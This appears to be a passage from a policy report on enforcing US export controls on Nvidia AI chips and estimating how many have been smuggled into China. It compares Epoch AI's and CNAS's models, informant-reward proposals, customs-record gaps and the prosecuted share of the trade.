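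Inspections are much more limited in China, because a visit needs the cooperation of the government the controls target. BIS had two enforcement staff there in 2023, according to Schneider and colleagues. Tang and Tran add that a buyer can redirect chips after import, hide the real user behind a shell company, or serve military and commercial customers from the same site. BIS can refuse the next licence for H200s if it isn't satisfied, but that won't recover chips already delivered.

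Sellers do their own checks and depend less on the host government because they can make access a condition of sale. On the customer form that BIS suggested in 2025, buyers state where the machines will be delivered and installed, and whether they plan to keep them in stock or resell them. An industry association has listed further steps that some chip companies take, including bans on resale, audits of distributors' sales data and anonymous reporting lines, but CNAS points out that the association doesn't name the companies. CNAS wants exporters to share their plans with BIS in confidence, and BIS to check periodically that exporters follow them.

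### Paying informants

People who handle the goods or the paperwork often know more than an inspector could learn in a day. In the Texas investigation, agents got help from an employee in Virginia and a representative of a logistics company. The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act would pay for such information.

The Stop Stealing our Chips Act would pay informants 10 to 30 per cent of the fines that BIS collects because of their original information, according to the Office of Senator Warner (2026), one of the bill's two original sponsors. The money would come from a fund financed by export-control fines. BIS would also have to set up a secure website for reports and keep informants' identities confidential. According to PolicyRisk's *Stop Stealing our Chips Act*, informants would be paid only if the collected fine exceeded $1 million, foreigners would qualify, and informants could sue an employer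 who retaliated.

Bill Sponsor's *Stop Stealing our Chips Act* reports that the Senate took up an amended text on 20 May 2026 and passed the bill by unanimous consent. The bill was awaiting action in the House on 11 June, according to whistleblower.law's *The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act Would Close a Critical Whistleblower Gap* (2026), a page by a law firm that represents whistleblowers. Like the Chip Security Act, the bill will lapse if it doesn't pass before this Congress ends in January.

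The model is the whistleblower programme that the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) has run since 2011. CNAS reports that the SEC has paid 444 people more than $2.2 billion. Awards are 10 to 30 per cent of a penalty, so CNAS infers from that total that the tips contributed to between $7 billion and $22 billion in penalties. IAPS's *Issue Brief* gives a lower figure of over $6 billion. Neither figure shows how much the SEC would have collected without the tips, but people from at least 130 countries have clearly responded to the offer of an award.

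CNAS also proposes allowing *qui tam* suits, in which a private person sues on the government's behalf and keeps part of the proceeds. Under the False Claims Act, which covers fraud against the US government, such suits produced about 90 per cent of the $2.2 billion recovered in fiscal 2022. Under the Senate bill, according to Lawfare, informants would instead report to BIS, which would investigate and collect the fines itself.

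Export fines can reach twice the value of the transaction, so a $120 million order could bring a fine of $240 million and a reward of $24 million to $72 million for the informant. But the reward is a share of what BIS collects, and Hao Global had almost no assets. Many of the SEC's targets, by contrast, are companies with money and a stock-market listing to protect. The bill would therefore work best as an incentive for employees of large server makers, distributors and data-centre operators. In the Taiwan case, some of the alleged conspirators worked for such companies and expected a share of the profits. Under the bill, a colleague could have legally made far more than that by reporting them.

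Informants abroad would take greater risks. A US law against retaliation offers little protection to someone whose employer is in Johor and whose contract forbids disclosing customers. CNAS suggests using visas more often for informants who have to leave their country. BIS would also need people to read the tips, and Kessler says his officials already have more leads than they can handle. CNAS warns that slow responses have weakened other whistleblower programmes.

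### Customs records, power, resale and repairs

Customs records can reveal signs of diversion without an inspector or informant, such as a shipment whose description doesn't fit its price. One example is the "storage chassis" sent to Shanghai at the price of servers. A smuggler can hide the mismatch by falsifying the price and product code as well. In 2023, Schneider and colleagues also wrote that BIS analysts couldn't match US trade records to controlled goods, because trade records and export controls classify products differently.

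National sales totals are easier to obtain but easier to misread. A surge can help investigators decide where to look, but it doesn't show what happened to the chips. CNAS treats Singapore's 18 per cent share of Nvidia's 2024 revenue as a sign of diversion, since Southeast Asia has few AI companies. But Megaspeed was a Singapore company whose data centres were in other countries, and data centres in the region also rent to customers elsewhere.

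Electricity use, which Malaysia plans to make data centres report, can hint that chips have left a site. But a meter can't distinguish a GPU from an old server or an electric heater, so an operator could run those to hide the missing chips. Suppose an operator diverts 3,000 B200s, worth about $208 million at the price reported for ByteDance's planned order. Using the 3 megawatts they would have drawn would cost about $2.6 million a year at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, which a smuggler could easily afford.

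Resale listings show what is on offer inside China. CNAS searched three Chinese websites and found 57 listings for restricted servers and 75 for individual GPUs, many with photographs. If a photograph includes a serial number, an investigator could use a registry to trace the first buyer. But some listings are probably fake, and one seller can post several for the same stock. Wall Street Journal reporters identified 70 sellers but could verify only 25. The biggest deals are the least likely to be listed, because large buyers negotiate directly with suppliers.

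Warranty claims may be more informative, because broken chips are hard to avoid. At CNAS's estimated failure rate, a data centre with 10,000 chips should have about 500 failures a year. If it never asks for a replacement, the chips may be switched off or somewhere else. A claim from China for a chip sold to Malaysia would be stronger evidence of smuggling. Smugglers can get round this by using local repair shops, keeping spares, or returning faulty chips through the company that first bought them. Requests for software updates are weaker evidence, since an owner can use a proxy to hide where a request came from, or download the update once elsewhere and copy it by hand.

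A front company can defeat several of these checks at once by keeping some of its chips and using them to run a real business, with power use, customers and breakdown reports. CNAS assumes that a cloud company used as a front might have to keep up to half its chips for this purpose. If so, the checks would reduce smuggling even if they never exposed the company, because it couldn't send those chips to China.

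## Estimating how many chips have been diverted

Warranty claims, resale listings and customs records each cover a small part of the trade. Researchers estimate the total by adding up the known cases and judging how many others have gone undetected. Such estimates could help BIS tell whether smuggling is growing and decide how many inspections it needs to carry out, but they depend heavily on the researchers' judgement about undetected cases.

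### Epoch AI's estimate for 2024 and 2025

By the end of 2025, smugglers had moved about 660,000 H100-equivalents into China, according to the median estimate in Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026). The 90 per cent interval runs from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The median is about 3 per cent of the world's AI compute, or roughly what the American AI company xAI had at the time.

The estimated 660,000 smuggled H100-equivalents would be about a third of China's compute. Known smuggling allegations add up to nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents, and Epoch AI estimates that China had lawfully imported or made about four times as many, or roughly 1.2 million. Adding the 660,000 brings the total to 1.86 million, which makes the smuggled share 35 per cent. The share would be about 19 per cent at the low end of the estimate's interval and 57 per cent at the high end.

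Epoch AI built two models to estimate the number of diverted chips. The diversion model starts from cases in which chips left the lawful supply chain, and the resale model starts from dealers inside China. In both, a computer picks a random value for each uncertain input, calculates a total and repeats this many times. The spread of the totals gives the uncertainty interval.

Two cases, Super Micro (about 141,000 H100-equivalents) and Megaspeed (about 111,000), make up almost 90 per cent of the alleged volume in the diversion model. Epoch AI assumes that between half and all of Super Micro's $2.5 billion of servers reached China, because the indictment says that "most" of them did. For Megaspeed, which faces no charges, it assumes between zero and 50,000 chips. It then cuts the total by about a fifth, since some reports will be false or exaggerated.

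Using the middle of each range, a simplified version of the calculation is:

(141,000 × 0.75 + 111,000 × 0.5 + 30,000 from other cases) × 0.8 ≈ 150,000

This is the volume in known cases that probably reached China. The last step is to divide it by the detection rate, the share of all smuggling that journalists or the authorities have found. Epoch AI's median estimate of this rate is about 25 per cent.

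| Detection rate | Total smuggled (H100-equivalents) |
|---|---|
| 10% | 1,500,000 |
| 25% | 600,000 |
| 60% | 250,000 |
| 80% | 190,000 |

The detection rate affects the estimate more than any other input, and it has the weakest evidence. Epoch AI based it partly on studies of tax evasion and corporate fraud, which suggest that about 25 and 33 per cent of offences, respectively, are detected. Its upper bound for the rate is 80 per cent in the main text but 60 per cent in a note. Epoch AI expects investigators to detect a larger share of chip smuggling than of some other illicit trades, because catching a repeat offender can also expose earlier shipments.

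The outcome of the Megaspeed investigation matters less. At a 25 per cent detection rate, the simplified total would fall from about 600,000 to about 435,000 if Megaspeed diverted nothing, and rise to about 790,000 if all 50,000 chips went to China.

The resale model multiplies the number of dealers in China by the number of chips each one sells. Epoch AI assumes there were 38 to 150 dealers in 2024 and 20 to 200 in 2025, when fewer news reports counted them. It generally assumes that each dealer sells 204 to 12,000 chips a year. For April to July 2025, when the US had also restricted the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia made for China, it raises the upper limit to an annual rate of 40,000. The Financial Times had reported that one dealer sold almost $400 million of chips in that period. Epoch AI then adds about a fifth to the total to cover buyers who arrange their own smuggling and don't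 use dealers whom reporters could find.

The diversion model has a median of about 530,000 H100-equivalents and the resale model about 700,000. Epoch AI combined them by averaging random samples from each, with more weight on the diversion model. This narrows the interval, because a low sample from one model is usually averaged with a higher one from the other. The combined estimate therefore starts at 290,000, although the separate models start at 180,000 and 230,000. The narrower interval would be reasonable if the models' errors were unrelated, but both models rely on much the same investigative journalism, so the true figure could fall below 290,000 more easily than the interval suggests.

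### The Center for a New American Security's estimate for 2024

Epoch AI took much of its resale model from CNAS, which estimated in June 2025 that smugglers had moved about 140,000 chips into China in 2024, with a range of 10,000 to several hundred thousand. At the median, smuggled chips would make up about 10 per cent of the training capacity and 6 per cent of the inference capacity that China acquired that year. These shares are lower than Epoch AI's estimate of a third partly because CNAS counts about a million legally imported H20s and a large number of Huawei chips.

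CNAS modelled two routes. In the main one, dealers use shell companies to buy modest numbers of chips from resellers abroad. The middle of CNAS's range is about 75 for the number of dealers and about 1,560 chips for each dealer's yearly sales (both are geometric means, which suit ranges this wide). Multiplying them gives about 118,000 chips, close to the published median.

However, the average in the news reports CNAS collected was only about 200 chips per dealer per year, or 14,000 chips for 70 dealers. CNAS used a much higher range because reporters had also found single deals of 2,000 to 4,800 chips, and because the most professional smugglers may avoid reporters. Both reasons are sensible, but this adjustment accounts for most of the 140,000 chips.

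The other route uses a real cloud company as a front. CNAS assumed one to ten such companies, each buying 10,000 to 100,000 chips a year and diverting 40 to 99 per cent of them. It gave only a 20 per cent chance that smugglers were using this route on a large scale alongside the dealers in 2024. The largest allegations since then, against Company-1 and Megaspeed, resemble this route more than the network of small dealers.

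CNAS also warns that its method probably understates how hard smuggling is, because it modelled only the ways the schemes could succeed.

### Why 140,000 and 660,000 are closer than they look

The two headline estimates cover different periods and use different units, so Epoch AI converted both to make them comparable for the same year. The ranges in the table are 90 per cent intervals.

| | CNAS | Epoch AI |
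|---|---|---|
| Period | 2024 | 2024 and 2025 |
| Headline median | 140,000 chips | 660,000 H100-equivalents |
| 2024, in chips | 136,000 (17,000–772,000) | 169,000 (66,000–440,000) |
| 2024, in H100-equivalents | 103,000 (13,000–599,000) | 159,000 (64,000–419,000) |
| 2025, in H100-equivalents | – | 480,000 (189,000–1,289,000) |
| Chips outside China used by Chinese companies | Not counted | Not counted |

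For 2024 alone, Epoch AI's median is about 25% higher in chips and about 50% higher in H100-equivalents. The gap is wider in H100-equivalents because Epoch AI thinks more of the smuggled chips were H100s or H200s and fewer were older A100s. The unit matters a lot because 10,000 A100s are about 3,000 H100-equivalents and 10,000 B200s are about 23,000, measured by peak 8-bit speed as in ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*

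Most of the remaining gap comes from the extra year. Chips installed abroad don't contribute to it, because both estimates exclude them. Neither total includes the 2,400 chips that the developer in the hard-drive case rented in Malaysia, and neither would include ByteDance's 36,000.

A third estimate, by the ChinaTalk analyst Aqib Zakaria, puts the two-year total at 452,000 H100-equivalents. Its agreement with the others is only weak evidence that they are right, because Zakaria started from CNAS's figure for 2024 and Epoch AI used CNAS's assumptions about dealers. A mistake in those assumptions would affect all three estimates.

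### Sales minus installed chips

Another way to estimate diversion is to count the chips that entered a country and subtract those that are still there. Epoch AI used this kind of calculation for its Megaspeed figure. Bloomberg reported that the company had imported at least 136,000 GPUs by November 2025, and that Nvidia had found the equivalent of about 86,000 at its sites. That leaves about 50,000 unaccounted for. But any chips that arrived after Nvidia's count would also look missing, which is one reason Epoch AI allows that none of the unaccounted-for chips may have gone to China.

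The same method could work for a whole country. Fernholz, in *Export-banned Nvidia chips are behind China’s most powerful AI models*, cites Epoch AI data showing that Malaysia imported 275,000 Nvidia AI chips in 2024 and 2025. Suppose researchers use satellite images, power contracts and company announcements to find 220,000 of them in Malaysian data centres. The calculation is then:

275,000 imported − 220,000 installed = 55,000 missing

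The figure of 220,000 is invented, and a real count could easily be wrong by 10 or 20 per cent. Malaysian operators rarely disclose what they run.

| Chips really installed | Error in the count | Chips really missing |
|---|---|---|
| 198,000 | 10% too high | 77,000 |
| 220,000 | None | 55,000 |
| 242,000 | 10% too low | 33,000 |
| 264,000 | 20% too low | 11,000 |
| 275,000 | 25% too low | 0 |

An error of 10 per cent in the 220,000 installed chips that the researchers counted changes the estimate of missing chips by 40 per cent, because the installed figure is four times as large. If the researchers overlooked 55,000 installed chips, they would report 55,000 smuggled chips when there were none. The method works best when most of the chips have been diverted, and worst when a small share has leaked from a large and busy market.

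Import figures have errors as well. Tom's Hardware reported that Taiwan's exports to Malaysia reached $1.87 billion in March 2025, but that figure covers computer systems in general. Nvidia's accounts are no better guide. Notebookcheck points out that the company reports revenue by where it bills the customer, not by where the goods go. Any estimate of diverted chips would also have to exclude those that a buyer has lawfully resold to a third country or that are still in boxes.

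Comparing two countries' customs records avoids having to count installed chips. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. Importers in China have less reason to lie than exporters in Malaysia, since Chinese law doesn't ban the sale of these chips. If the whole $3.2 billion gap were smuggled AI servers at Super Micro's prices, they would amount to about 180,000 H100-equivalents, more than a quarter of Epoch AI's median estimate. Some of the gap may come from legitimate trade, such as ordinary servers or goods that only passed through Malaysia, so Epoch AI calls the records "consistent with" smuggling. The records are still useful because they don't depend on what dealers say or on a guessed detection rate.

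### How much has reached the courts

The servers in the Super Micro case cost about $17,700 per H100-equivalent, according to Epoch AI's figures. At that price, 660,000 H100-equivalents would be worth about $11.7 billion, much more than the three main criminal cases involve.

| Case | Widest figure | Goods that prosecutors say reached China |
|---|---|---|
| Super Micro | $2.5 billion ordered | At least $510 million |
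| Texas | $160 million bought or sought | About $50 million |
| Taiwan | $40 million delivered | $40 million |
| Total | $2.7 billion | $600 million |
| Share of $11.7 billion | 23% | 5% |

On these figures, prosecutors have brought charges over roughly 5% to 25% of the trade, but the comparison is rough. The $510 million covers only about three weeks of shipments. Cases take time to appear, so more charges may follow over chips smuggled in 2025, and some of the Taiwanese servers may have left after the period that Epoch AI covers. Valuing the trade at Chinese resale prices, which Epoch AI puts at up to twice the manufacturer's price, would also increase its estimated size and reduce the prosecuted share.

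Epoch AI built its total partly from these same cases, by assuming that about a quarter of all smuggling has come to light, so the 23 per cent in the table does not confirm that assumption. If the true detection rate is 60 per cent, prosecutors have covered much more of the trade than the table shows.

### Nvidia's denials and rival figures

Nvidia long disputed that its chips were being diverted. Jensen Huang said in 2025 that there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion", according to CyberScoop. In May that year, when Anthropic warned of smuggling worth hundreds of millions of dollars, an Nvidia spokesperson mocked "tall tales" of chips hidden in fake baby bumps or packed with live lobsters, according to PC Gamer's *Financial Times report suggests chip smugglers shifted an alleged $1 billion worth*. In December The Information reported that the Chinese developer DeepSeek had used thousands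 of chips that smugglers took apart abroad and brought into China. Nvidia called such claims "far-fetched", according to HeadTopics' *Nvidia AI Chips Still Reach China Despite US Export Controls*.

Huang has since conceded to the Senate that smuggling happens, and Hsu has pleaded guilty to it, so the denials are now weak evidence against the trade's existence. They are a more reasonable objection to estimates of its size, because much of the evidence consists of sellers' claims that nobody has checked.

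Researchers who count only documented chips get very small totals. The non-profit C4ADS (2026) found that Chinese universities and research institutes bought at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips, worth $1.7 million, between July 2025 and January 2026. It also traced $13.4 million of Nvidia GPUs through countries such as Vietnam, India and Malaysia from 2022 to 2025, according to Tom's Hardware's *Investigation details how billions' worth of export-restricted Nvidia AI chips are sold*. These figures include only chips that the records name, so they would miss a server declared as a "storage chassis". They provide a lower bound, but it is too low to help much in checking the larger estimates.

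The research firm SemiAnalysis thinks the trade is much bigger. It estimates that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia hardware has reached China, and claims that the Commerce Department came to a similar conclusion, according to Tom's Hardware's *Mass smuggling of up to 1.5 million Nvidia AI GPUs could be*. SemiAnalysis didn't give a number of chips, so Tom's Hardware divided the total by each chip's rated power, which gives 1.5 million B200s at 1,000 watts or 2.1 million H200s at 700 watts. Either would be above the top of Epoch AI's range. But if the 1.5 gigawatts includes cooling and the rest of each server, for a total of 2,000 watts per chip, the number falls to 750,000. The SemiAnalysis figure may also include chips smuggled in 2026.

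Fernholz says Epoch AI estimated that about two million advanced chips entered China covertly in 2024 and 2025. But Epoch AI's April report gives an estimate of 466,000, with an upper end of about 1.1 million.

### Following the trend

The estimates have risen quickly. In October 2023, CNAS (2023) guessed that smugglers would bring hundreds of restricted chips, or possibly a few thousand, into China that year. An undated article by Epoch AI put the number at tens of thousands, compared with about a million Nvidia chips delivered lawfully in 2024. The rise reflects both real growth and better reporting, so the figures from different years don't form a reliable trend.

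Epoch AI's median estimates for 2024 and 2025 are easier to compare because one group produced both. The number of smuggled chips rose by about two-thirds, from 169,000 to 280,000, while their total computing power tripled. The average smuggled chip went from slightly less powerful than an H100 to about 1.7 times as powerful, as smugglers switched to Blackwell chips. An agency that counted only seized boxes would miss most of the increase in computing power.

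Even this comparison depends on how much attention the trade gets. If journalists stop writing about dealers, or prosecutors announce several old cases at once, the known volume changes even if smuggling doesn't. Epoch AI would then have to adjust its estimate of the detection rate, for which it has little direct evidence. Random inspections or a registry would provide such evidence by showing what share of chips is missing from places where nobody had reported a problem.

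Researchers are already building on the estimates. The Institute for Progress assumes that smugglers will bring 276,000 chips into China in 2026, or 4 per cent of what American chipmakers planned to produce, according to Expansión's *Contrabando de chips genera daños de hasta 2,500 mdd* (2026). Expansión presents this figure as following from CNAS's estimate of 140,000. If CNAS was wrong about how many chips an average dealer sells, the error may have carried over into the 2026 forecast.
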